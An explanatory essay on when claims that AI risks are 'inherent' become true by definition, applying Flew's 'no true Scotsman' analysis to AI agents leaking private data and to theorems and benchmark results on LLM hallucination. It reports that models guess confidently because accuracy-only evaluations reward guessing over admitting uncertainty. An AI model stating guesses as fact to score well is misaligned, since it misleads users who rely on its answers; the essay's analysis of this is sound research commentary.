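# When claims that AI risks are inherent become true by definition, and how to keep them testable

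## How a claim about inherent risk can stop saying anything

People who argue about AI safety often disagree about whether a given risk is inherent or operational. An inherent risk belongs to every system of a stated kind, so removing it means giving up something that makes the system that kind. An operational risk comes from how people build, configure or run particular systems, so engineers can remove it without changing the kind of system. A company or legislature can have an operational risk repaired, but it must either accept an inherent risk or do without the systems. At first, evidence can support or overturn either claim, but people can defend both in ways that make them untestable, and they may not notice they are doing so.

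In an invented example, a critic says that AI agents, which are systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps, often with software tools, inherently leak private data. A developer then builds an agent that reads its user's mail, books travel and pays bills. People try hard for a year to get private data out of it and fail. The critic replies that it is not a real agent, because a real agent acts freely on whatever it knows, and a system that never leaks private data plainly doesn't. Nothing anyone builds could now show the critic to be wrong, because the critic would not count any system that kept its data private as a real agent.

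### Flew's Scotsman

The English philosopher Antony Flew described this manoeuvre in *God & Philosophy* (1966) with the example of someone who claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When Scots turn up who do, the speaker takes the sugar as proof that they are not true Scotsmen. The better-known version comes from Flew's *Thinking about Thinking* (1975). A Scottish chauvinist reads in the newspaper about a sex maniac in England and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later, the same paper reports something worse about a man from Aberdeen. Flew writes that the chauvinist ought to retreat, perhaps to a weaker claim about most or some Scots. Instead, the chauvinist says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing.

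Accounts of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy usually give three conditions: the speaker does not openly withdraw the refuted claim, offers a modified claim whose definition excludes the counterexample, and uses rhetoric to support the change, typically a word such as "true", "real" or "genuine". The critic of AI agents meets all three. The main problem is that the critic never openly withdrew the original claim. If the critic had said "I was wrong about agents in general, but I still expect agents with open web access to leak", the developer would have had no complaint and could have tested the new claim.

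A *definitional retreat* is answering a counterexample by changing the meaning of a word in the claim, without withdrawing the original claim. The result is *tautological collapse*, in which the claim becomes true by definition and contains no information about the world.

### The logic of the retreat

Write A(x) for "x is an AI agent" and R(x) for "x leaks private data". The critic began with:

∀x (A(x) → R(x))

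In words, everything that is an agent leaks. A single agent *a* for which A(a) is true and R(a) is false refutes it, and the developer built one. The critic then put a new class in place of the old. Call it A*, and let A*(x) mean "A(x) and R(x)". The claim becomes ∀x (A*(x) → R(x)), and with the definition written out it is:

∀x ((A(x) ∧ R(x)) → R(x))

The statement "every agent that leaks, leaks" is true whether all agents leak, none do, or nobody ever builds one, so it gives no information about whether agents leak. The Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* makes the same point with swans. If a "true" swan is white by definition, then "all true swans are white" is no more substantive than "all white swans are white".

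A hospital manager who is thinking of buying an agent learns something from the claim "agents leak private data", because it applies to the agent on offer. If the claim becomes "real agents leak private data", and only agents that leak count as real, she learns nothing from it until she has found out whether this agent leaks, which is what she wanted to know.

The original claim is still false after the redefinition. *Defining the No True Scotsman Fallacy* (2011), a blog post that compares rival definitions of the fallacy, argues that the move is not strictly a fallacy, because redefining a word is not an inference and so cannot be a faulty one. Following Flew's own 1984 dictionary entry, the post says the harm is that the speaker and audience may come away believing that the original claim survived.

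Few people write the risk into the definition as directly as A* does. Most use an intermediate property, as the critic did with "acts freely on whatever it knows". Whether the claim can be tested then depends on how we tell that an agent has that property. If the only sign of acting freely is that data gets out, the claim is true by definition. If an engineer can check for the property separately, for example by looking at the agent's permissions, the critic has a narrower claim that could still be false. That claim is ∀x ((A(x) ∧ B(x)) → R(x)), where B(x) means that x has those permissions.

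### The mirror image

The developer can empty the word "operational" just as thoroughly. Suppose that the developer calls leaks operational and, when the critic asks what that means, answers that some conceivable change would remove them. In symbols, R is operational if there is a change *c* such that R does not occur after *c*:

∃c ¬R after c

This definition doesn't limit what counts as a change, so switching the agent off or never building it would qualify. Either change would prevent the leak, which makes leaking an operational risk. The same reasoning makes every risk of any other system operational. For example, a crash would be an operational risk of aircraft because the airline could choose not to fly them.

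An obvious repair is to require that an agent still exists after the change. This makes "operational" a claim that could be false again, provided that the developer has said what counts as an agent. But the word "conceivable" is still very broad. A risk is *fixable in principle* if some conceivable change would remove it, however impractical the change is and whether or not anyone knows how to make it. A developer who means only this can respond to every failed fix by saying that a better one is conceivable. A proof that no system could do an agent's work without leaking would still refute the claim, but without such a proof, no number of failed fixes counts against it.

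Neither definition separates inherent risks from operational ones. The critic's makes any risk inherent, since the critic can write any risk into the meaning of the system's name, while the developer's makes every risk operational. If an agent leaks information, the critic says that leaking is part of being an agent, and the developer says that nobody has made the repair yet. If it doesn't leak, the critic says it isn't an agent, and the developer says the repair worked. So no outcome requires either of them to change their view.

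### Empty claims and stubborn people

Flew's earlier *Theology and Falsification* illustrates the general worry with a parable. Two explorers find a clearing full of flowers and weeds, and one says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, put up an electrified fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but find no gardener. The believer responds to each failure by qualifying the claim, saying that the gardener is invisible, then intangible, then without scent or sound. The sceptic finally asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications" and concluded that a statement that rules nothing out also asserts nothing. His test was to ask the believer what would disprove the claim. The same question is useful to ask both sides of the dispute about agents.

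This principle is too strong, however. In *Antony Flew on Religious Language*, the philosopher Stephen Law (2023) agrees that tautologies say nothing about the world, since they hold however the world turns out. But he denies that a claim becomes a tautology merely because somebody refuses to give it up. His example is Young Earth creationism, the belief that the universe is about 6,000 years old. Some creationists will explain away any evidence, including fossils and starlight. Yet they clearly hold a theory, because they use it to explain things, and the rest of us can understand those explanations and find them bad. Their claim is meaningful but false, and the fault lies in how they treat evidence.

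Law's objection seems right, and it narrows the charge that anyone can fairly bring against the critic of AI agents. If the critic says that a year of testing was too short, or that the testers were not skilled enough, the word "agent" has kept its meaning and the claim is as open to refutation as before. *Defining the No True Scotsman Fallacy* gives an everyday example. Yolanda says that four vitamin C tablets a day prevent colds, Juanita takes them and catches one, and Yolanda suggests that the tablets were bad. It is a weak excuse, but somebody could test the tablets. In his reply to the theologian Basil Mitchell, Flew granted that he should have distinguished between qualifying an assertion in response to awkward evidence and admitting that things look bad while searching for an explanation. Only changing what the claim says can turn it into a tautology. If someone searches for explanations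 forever, that is a reason to distrust their judgement, but it does not make the claim true by definition.

### Three meanings of "inherent"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "inherent." The claim "AI agents inherently leak private data" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would refute each.

It can mean that the risk is *universal*, that every member of the class has it. This is the claim in the formula above, and one agent that does not leak is enough to refute it. No test can show that an agent will never leak, so in practice the parties also need to agree on a rate, such as one leak in so many thousand attempts, below which an agent counts as not leaking. A *fix* is then a change after which the risk no longer occurs, or occurs below that rate.

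"Inherent" can also mean that the risk is *inseparable* from what the system does, so that nobody can remove it without losing the function. For example, a kitchen knife too blunt to cut a finger is also too blunt to cut an onion. An agent that leaks nothing because it refuses to open any mail refutes the universal claim that every agent leaks data, but not this one. To refute this one, the developer needs an agent that keeps data private and still does the job. The critic therefore has to say beforehand what the job is and how well an agent must do it. Otherwise the critic can always name some function that the safe agent has lost, even if it is only the function of passing data on freely, and the claim becomes true by definition.

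The word can also mean that the risk is there by *default*, unless someone acts to prevent it, just as milk goes sour unless someone chills it. The developer's agent is no evidence against this claim, because someone who holds it expects that leak-free agents will exist and that their makers had to work to prevent leaks. An agent that doesn't leak even though nobody took any precaution would refute it. The critic therefore has to say in advance what counts as a precaution, because almost any feature of a well-behaved system can look like one afterwards.

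An inherent risk in the strict sense is both universal and inseparable. A risk that is inherent only by default is operational under the same definitions, because people can remove it and still have the same kind of system. So a critic who calls a risk inherent, meaning "by default", and a developer who calls it operational may agree about the facts and differ only about how much work prevention takes and whether anyone will do it. That difference is often important, but arguing about the nature of agents won't settle it.

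### When changing the definition is right

It is sometimes legitimate to answer a counterexample by saying that it falls outside the class. Love of All Wisdom (2014), a philosophy blog, gives the example of someone who says that all fish breathe through gills rather than lungs. A second person objects that whales are fish and have lungs. The first speaker replies that whales may look like fish but are not truly fish, because they breathe through lungs. This reply has the same form as the one in the Scotsman example, yet anyone who knows a little biology will side with the first speaker. The blog distinguishes the two cases by whether the speaker changed the definition to escape the counterexample or already had a different one in mind.

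Zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish for reasons unrelated to winning an argument about lungs. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the case to illustrate *explication*, the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one for a theoretical purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists his four criteria for the new concept: it should be similar enough to the old one to do its work, more exact, fruitful (useful in stating laws and generalisations) and, other things being equal, simple. All four are matters of degree, and the similarity criterion allows even clear cases to be reclassified, as whales were. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) sets out the details. The everyday concept *fish* works well for fishmongers, but for biology Carnap replaced it with *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded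 aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales.

The new definition doesn't mention lungs, so one can exclude a whale for being warm-blooded without asking how it breathes. The claim that all fish breathe through gills rather than lungs can therefore still be refuted, and lungfish refute it, since they are cold-blooded and aquatic but have lungs. The reply in the blog's dialogue was weaker than it looked because it excluded whales for having lungs.

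Even a good redefinition has a drawback. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept does not solve the problem people had with the old one; it is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words and rightly disappear when the words improve. That answer may work for philosophical puzzles, but it is less help to someone who made a definite claim with the old word. If "agent" had a clear enough meaning for the developer's system to count as one, the critic's old claim was false, and redefining the word does not make it true.

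The best definition also depends on what people need it for, as a New York trial illustrates. The state required inspection of all fish oil to protect buyers from contaminated goods, and inspectors could collect $25 for each barrel that escaped it. As the Historical Society of the New York Courts recounts in *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd bought three barrels of whale oil without inspection and pleaded that whale oil is not fish oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified for him that a whale is no more a fish than a man is. The jury took fifteen minutes to find for the inspector. Zoologists were less united than Mitchill made it sound. Linnaeus had placed whales among the mammals, but according to the Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1815, the naturalist Thomas Pennant objected and kept them with the fishes. The historian Burnett (2009) finds that naturalists, whalemen, oil traders and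 ordinary New Yorkers each had a plausible account of what a whale was, fitted to their own occupations. Judd's definition was respectable, but it was the wrong one for a law meant to protect people buying oil.

### Is it a true fallacy?

If an exclusion can be proper, then some people accused of the No True Scotsman fallacy have not committed one. In *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a True Fallacy?* (2017), the philosopher Robert Ian Anderson argues that it may not always be a fallacy, and that context decides. He considers what the speaker meant, where the word "true" appears in the sentence, and whether the conversation was about classification and definition to begin with. His notes cite the Scotch Whisky Regulations 2009. A merchant who says that a bottle from Japan is not true Scotch isn't evading anything, because the definition is in a statute that anyone can look up.

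In a companion paper, *Arguing About Religious Identity and the No True Scotsman Fallacy*, Anderson (2017) argues that the accusation often presumes that belonging to a group simply means meeting fixed conditions. He prefers a prototype theory, on which people classify by closeness to an ideal example. Someone who says that no true Christian would do such a thing may have had an ideal Christian in mind from the start, and the added "true" only makes that clear. The accuser can even be the one who changes a word's meaning. In the forum post *dissolving scotsmen*, Alice always uses the name of a political creed in one sense, while Bob, who accuses her of the fallacy, switches between two.

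These are good defences of the speaker's honesty, but they do less to show that the claim is informative. Suppose the critic of AI agents had an ideal agent in mind all along, and leaking data was part of that ideal. Then the critic never changed the claim's meaning, and the accusation of retreat fails. But "agents inherently leak private data" was then true by definition from the start, and it never told anyone anything about the systems that companies build. Nobody else can check what a speaker had in mind, so anyone can use this defence, including people who made up the ideal on the spot.

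### The two-question test

In the cases that follow, we therefore ask two questions about any claim that a risk is inherent. This test is our own working tool. Neither Flew nor Anderson proposes it, although Love of All Wisdom comes close to proposing half of it.

The timing question is whether someone stated the boundary of the *system class*, the set of systems that the claim is about, before the counterexample appeared. Only what people said or wrote counts, because that leaves a record. The independence question is whether one can apply the boundary without first knowing whether the risk is present. The Fallacy Files has a clear example of a boundary that fails this second test. According to the founding book of Alcoholics Anonymous, no real alcoholic ever recovers control of his drinking. If recovering control shows that a drinker was never a real alcoholic, nobody can be sure that a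 drinker is one until he has died without recovering control.

| | One can apply the boundary without asking about the risk | One must ask about the risk first |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone stated it before the counterexample** | The claim is testable. A system inside the boundary and without the risk refutes it. | Nobody retreated, but the claim was true by definition from the start. |
| **It appeared only afterwards** | The narrower claim is new and testable. The old one is still refuted. | Tautological collapse. |

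The critic in the opening exchange falls in the bottom right-hand corner. The critic added "acts freely on whatever it knows" only after the developer presented the agent, and the only reason given for denying that the agent acted freely was that it didn't leak. If the critic had cited a published definition of "agent" that required, say, unrestricted web access, and the developer's system had lacked that access, the critic could fairly have excluded the system, and it would not have refuted the claim.

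The test also works for the word "operational", with small changes. The test is then whether the developer said beforehand what a repaired system must still be and do, and whether others can check a system against that requirement without looking at whether the risk is gone. A developer who counts not building the agent as a repair has set no such requirement.

Judd's case shows a limit of the test. His boundary passes both questions, since Linnaeus had drawn it decades earlier and one can apply it without asking whether a barrel needs inspection. He still lost, because the statute was about a different class. The test can show whether a claim is refutable, but buyers and regulators have to ask separately whether it is about the systems they actually have to deal with.

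## Hallucination: proofs that language models must state falsehoods

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Sometimes it presents a plausible false statement as fact, which researchers call a *hallucination*. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Mark Russinovich and colleagues (2025) count hallucination among three risks they call inherent in LLMs. Other researchers have offered proofs that it must happen.

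In the invented example, the critic of AI agents had only an assertion, and one well-behaved agent was enough to refute it. Nobody can refute a valid theorem by building a better chatbot. But a theorem covers only the systems and errors that fit its definitions, and these may not be the ones people have in mind when they read the paper's title.

### A truth built to contradict the models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, ask whether anyone can eliminate hallucination completely. They ignore the details of neural networks and treat a trained LLM as any computer program that takes in a string of text, always finishes, and returns a string. The truth is a function too. Call it f, and let f(s) be the one correct output for the input s. The model learns from examples of f, and h[i] is the state of model h after i examples. The model hallucinates with respect to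 f if it gets at least one input wrong at every stage of its training:

∀i ∃s h[i](s) ≠ f(s)

A model fails this standard if it gives a wrong answer for even one of infinitely many possible inputs. Any output other than f(s) counts as a hallucination, whether or not it is plausible.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose that a program can list all the models in some class, in all their states of training. Such a list exists for today's LLMs, because they all finish their work within a known kind of time limit. Give each model state a row and each input a column, and fill in the answers. In this invented example the answers are numbers:

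| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 0** | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| **Model 1** | 2 | **7** | 5 |
| **Model 2** | 4 | 0 | **5** |
| **The "truth" f** | 5 | 8 | 6 |

For each input, f gives the bold answer on the diagonal plus one. Model 0 is then wrong about input 0, model 1 about input 1, and so on down the list, however long it is. If f instead gives each input an answer that differs from those of all the models numbered up to and including that input, each model makes infinitely many errors. Model 2, for example, is wrong about input 2 and every input after it. Xu and colleagues then apply the argument to a list of only one model, and conclude that for any computable model there is some truth about which it hallucinates.

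The order of the quantifiers matters here. For every person there is a question that she can't answer, but it doesn't follow that there is a question nobody can answer. Compare:

- For every model there is a truth that it gets wrong. (∀h ∃f)
- There is a truth that every model gets wrong. (∃f ∀h)

The general theorem has the first form. The theorem about lists comes closer to the second, since every model on the list hallucinates about the same f, but constructing f requires knowing the list first. And f is itself computable, since its value for input 2, for example, is model 2's output plus one. Xu and colleagues count every computable function of this kind as a possible LLM, so a program that computes f is a model, absent from the list, that never hallucinates about f.

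These proofs show that no single learner can learn every computable function from examples. This is a real limit, similar to one that the learning theorist Mark Gold established in 1967. But users need a model that is right about the world they live in, not one that would be right whatever the truth turned out to be. The proofs guarantee errors by defining the correct answers as the models' answers plus one, and facts about the real world are not defined that way.

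*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025, a different Xu) includes an exchange that shows how odd the constructed truth can be. A tester asks a model what one plus one is. The model answers two, and the tester says the answer is three. After retraining, the model answers three, and the tester says four. Eventually the model says it doesn't know, and the tester marks that wrong too. The model is certain to fail, but few people would call its failures hallucinations.

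Xu and colleagues also list tasks that are not rigged against the model, because the correct answer is fixed in advance. One is to write out every string of length n in a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than a thousand trillion such strings, and a model whose running time grows only as a power of n cannot write them all once n is large enough. But such a model can still avoid stating a falsehood by replying that the list is too long to write out.

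### Conditions stated in advance

In the discussion after their proofs, Xu and colleagues limit the result in two ways. If a model can draw on a database, a search engine or a calculator, it receives information about f from outside its training examples, and they write that their main theorem then does not apply. They also allow *abstention*, in which a model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". They set no limit on how often a model can abstain, and they note that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

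By the two-question test, these limits are not a retreat from the title. They appear in the same paper as the theorem, so they were not a response to someone's counterexample. Anyone can also check whether a model has a search engine without first counting its errors. The paper ultimately defends the narrower claim that an LLM trained only on input-output pairs will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver.

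The title and abstract are still broader than this. The abstract extends the result to real-world LLMs without qualification, although the paper mentions that ChatGPT had begun to use search engines and calculators. Whether a model with such tools is still a "pure" language model is a separate dispute. But if someone cites the title against a chatbot that searches the web, and then, when the chatbot does well, replies that the theorem was only about models without outside knowledge, they keep the theorem but give up their claim about the chatbot.

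The exemption for tools is also broader than the mathematics supports. A model plus a fixed database is still a computer program that takes in a string and returns one, so the diagonal construction can produce a truth that contradicts the combination's answers too. A tool is exempt only if its contents depend on the truth, as when somebody keeps the database correct.

The paper also uses "hallucination" inconsistently when a model abstains. Its formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever it differs from f(s), so a model that always gives this answer hallucinates about nearly everything. In the paper's later discussion, the same model never hallucinates. Readers may not notice the change in meaning. Under the discussion's more natural meaning, the result is that any model that answers at least one question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world,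 which is equally true of a doctor or an encyclopaedia.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it. They describe a single truth about which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. (This truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that got everything right.) They argue that the result has no bearing on the failures users see, because it concerns how many inputs a model gets wrong, not how often anyone enters them.

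Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on, and that a model answers only the first twenty correctly. It errs on infinitely many questions, but the probability that a user asks one of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. So the theorem could be true of a chatbot even if no user ever noticed it make an error.

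The paper's main result is that there is a training method that can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth is and whatever questions users tend to ask. It needs enough training examples, all with acceptable answers and drawn from the same distribution as the questions users will ask later. The proof uses a method called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer, returns the stored answer when the same question comes up again, and otherwise returns nothing. With enough data, the stored questions include almost everything users are likely to ask.

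The number of examples needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the length of the questions. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives more than 10⁷¹ strings of fifty characters. To cover questions of that length, the memoriser needs more examples than that, which is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the structure of language, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. They don't recommend the Rote Memorizer, and they note that real models need less data because language does have structure.

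They conclude from this that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault. They say this follows from the mere existence of a good enough combination of the two, "regardless of whether it is realistically preparable".

This is partly right. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine, the diagonal argument doesn't explain why, and something about the chatbot's data or training presumably does. But the conclusion can easily turn into the claim that hallucination is operational, which means only that it is fixable in principle. If a company doubles its training data and the errors continue, one can say that it needed more, and the theorem guarantees that some amount would have been enough. No result a company could obtain would count against the claim.

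The theorem also requires little of a model after the repair. The paper counts any computable function as a language model, even a giant table of stored answers. Most people who want a chatbot that hallucinates less also want it to answer questions that nobody has asked before. To call hallucination operational in a useful sense, a developer would have to claim that a model of the present kind, trained on data that someone could collect, will err less often than some stated rate. That claim may well be true, but it needs evidence from real models.

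### Why not just say "I don't know"?

Bowen Xu agrees with Suzuki and colleagues about what he calls the closed world, where future questions resemble past ones. But he thinks intelligent systems have to work in an open world, where tasks are unlimited and the future may not be like the past. He gives the example of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same hour every day and concludes that it always will be, but one day the farmer kills it.

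Bowen Xu separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, the model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct this because the data are finite. In false generalisation, the model extends a pattern from its data to a new case and gets it wrong. Xu holds that nothing can prevent false generalisation in an open world. He classes errors that arise because the world has changed, such as giving a country's former capital, as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination.

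He accepts abstention for some questions, such as impossible problems, where a model can say that it can't solve them. But he rejects it as a general cure, because nobody wants an intelligent machine that only repeats what it has memorised, like a database search program. If someone tells it that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, it should be able to work out 1 × 2. He also doesn't think a second model could solve the problem by catching the first one's errors, because the second model would have to generalise to unseen cases too.

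This is a claim that hallucination is inseparable from an intelligent system's job, as sharpness is from a kitchen knife's. Bowen Xu says what that job is, and one can check whether a system answers new questions before asking whether it hallucinates. The Rote Memorizer fails that check, so Xu can fairly exclude it without a late change of definition.

One of the argument's two weak points, though, is the step from "cannot guarantee" to "inevitable". In an open world nothing guarantees that the next generalisation will be correct, but that doesn't show that any particular system will make a mistake, or how often. By the same reasoning all humans hallucinate, as Bowen Xu accepts, so the claim gives no reason to trust an LLM less than a person.

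He also considers only extreme abstention. A model can do something between answering everything and answering only what it has memorised. It could work out 1 × 2 and still decline to give a stranger's birthday. His point about the second model shows that such a model would sometimes misjudge which questions to decline, so some errors would remain. Experiments are needed to measure how many, and how many good answers the model would withhold.

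### Calibration and birthdays

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) contains the theorem that comes closest to predicting an error rate. The researchers are mostly at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Their theorem concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They make the generous assumption that this text contains no errors.

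They begin with a sorting task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones of the sort found in the training text and half of them falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to sort the true from the false. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because it assigns a probability to each statement. Accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and reject it otherwise. Let err_sort be the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly, and err the share of false statements in the text that it generates. Then:

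err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The fraction |V|/|E| is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, there are 364 wrong dates for a person's birthday.

The last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, and likewise for other percentages. The theorem uses only a weak version of this, which concerns the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. If these statements make up 60% of the training distribution, they should make up about 60% of what the model generates, and δ is the difference between the two percentages. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because as long as there is a difference, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

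The inequality holds because both kinds of sorting error lead to false output. If the model accepts a falsehood, it has given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E| and will generate it that often. The same falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so the error counts at least twice as much in generation as in sorting. If the model rejects a truth, it has given that truth too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other low-probability statements, nearly all of which are false.

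For some facts, a model has no basis for sorting true statements from false ones. A person's name doesn't reveal her birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays the model will have to state are ones it has never seen. It sorts half of the statements about those birthdays wrongly, which makes err_sort about 10%, and twice 10% gives a hallucination rate of at least 20%. The exact theorem subtracts small corrections, which bring the figure down to about 19.3%, less δ, with ten billion training examples.

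The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a step that resembles the diagonal argument. Training can't depend on birthdays the model never saw, so we can imagine choosing those dates at random after training ends. Xu and colleagues also choose the truth after the model is fixed, but they choose it to contradict the model. Treating birthdays as random is reasonable, which is the main reason to take this result more seriously than theirs as a description of actual models.

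The theorem allows for training text in which many people write "I don't know", but such text doesn't make the model abstain often enough to prevent hallucination. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the people who wrote the text did. People who write a birthday in an obituary usually know it, so a model that imitates them states birthdays with the same confidence but without the knowledge.

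### What happens to the theorem when someone fixes the model

Not every language model is subject to this bound. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* article, points out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites error-free training text. Pretraining aims to match the distribution of the text, and both models do this badly, so they are badly calibrated. The *Nature* article applies the same reasoning to finished products. Further training should stop models from hallucinating, and such models "hence should be poorly calibrated".

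So every well-calibrated model hallucinates about facts like these, and a model that has stopped is no longer well calibrated. This claim passes both parts of the two-question test, despite its resemblance to the no-true-Scotsman fallacy. An auditor can estimate δ by comparing samples of training text with samples of the model's output, without checking whether any particular statement is true. Calibration was also a condition from the start, since Kalai and Vempala put it in the title of their 2024 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

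The *Nature* article has a simpler example of a clear boundary between models that must make an error and models that can avoid it. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. When it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it has only "out of" to go on, so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A model that takes in the whole sentence can get both right, and nobody would call it evasive to say that this is not a trigram model, because anyone can check by counting the words it uses.

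However, the bound may be sound but, like Samuel Judd's definition of fish, cover the wrong class. Most people use chatbots that were trained extensively after pretraining, and the bound describes models before that training. In the terms used earlier, hallucination is inherent in calibrated models but inherent only by default in LLMs as a whole. Kalai and colleagues themselves deny that it is an inherent deficiency of LLMs.

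OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), more bluntly lists "hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, on the grounds that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Taken alone, this argument is no better than the one from unlimited data, because it doesn't show that a model can tell when to abstain and still be useful. The announcement suggests that knowing when to abstain may be easier than answering correctly. Its example is a small model that knows no Māori and can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

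### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess even when they could abstain because the tests developers use to choose between models reward guessing. They examined ten widely used evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. The rest mark "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A model that doesn't know a birthday therefore does better to guess a date, since the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining.

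An old remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect p − L(1 − p) points from giving it. This is more than zero when:

p > L/(1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of L = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, with L = 3 more than 75%, and with L = 9 more than 90%. For a blind guess at a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes not answering the better choice.

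To see how much abstention helps and what it costs, Kalai and colleagues gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. They then added a simple precaution. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and if not, it abstained. The article reports scores with and without a one-point penalty, and the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers:

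| | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| **GPT-5** | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| **Grok 4** | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Errors fell by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two thirds for the others. Every model also lost correct answers, because its answers were sometimes inconsistent on questions it had got right. For each correct answer lost, the precaution removed roughly two to four wrong ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much errors harm the user. A developer who adopted the precaution would see the model drop in the rankings on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

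The article proposes stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. When the researchers did this, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, abstaining makes no sense, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. But stating the penalty did not by itself make the models careful enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no precaution, all four models had negative scores, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

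The precaution takes few resources and no new data, and the same LLM still answers questions afterwards. A large part of these models' hallucination is therefore operational in a testable sense. The remaining errors, on 9% to 20% of all questions, are what we would expect from Bowen Xu's argument, since a model that makes the same mistake twice passes its own check. They don't prove him right, because Kalai and colleagues chose the precaution for its simplicity and say that more effective ones exist.

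A smaller comparison in the same article shows how much one added instruction can change a model's error rate. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini, a later model, answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. The researchers then told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate more than tripled to 76.7%, although the model and its knowledge were unchanged.

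### What a hallucination rate can show

Models differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" from its AA-Omniscience test. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The same calculation on the first pair of SimpleQA results above gives a rate of about 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini.

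GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both LLMs, so a rate as high as o4-mini's isn't unavoidable for an LLM. Anyone who had claimed it was would have to withdraw the claim or explain why GPT-5-mini doesn't count. But the gap doesn't refute any of the theorems. Xu and colleagues' theorem is compatible with any rate on a real test, even zero, because the test is finite and the models' errors may lie outside it. The bound in *Nature* applies to calibrated models, and these two may not be calibrated in the required sense, since both have had further training.

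The rate by itself also doesn't show which of two models makes fewer errors. Suppose one model answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly at the other five. Its hallucination rate is 100%, but it has made only five errors. Another answers 20 correctly, guesses wrongly at eight and declines 72. Its rate is only 10%, but it has made more errors and been far less useful. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. As GPT-5-mini's results suggest, some of the difference between models may come from how developers have trained or instructed them to handle uncertainty, rather than from differences in their knowledge.

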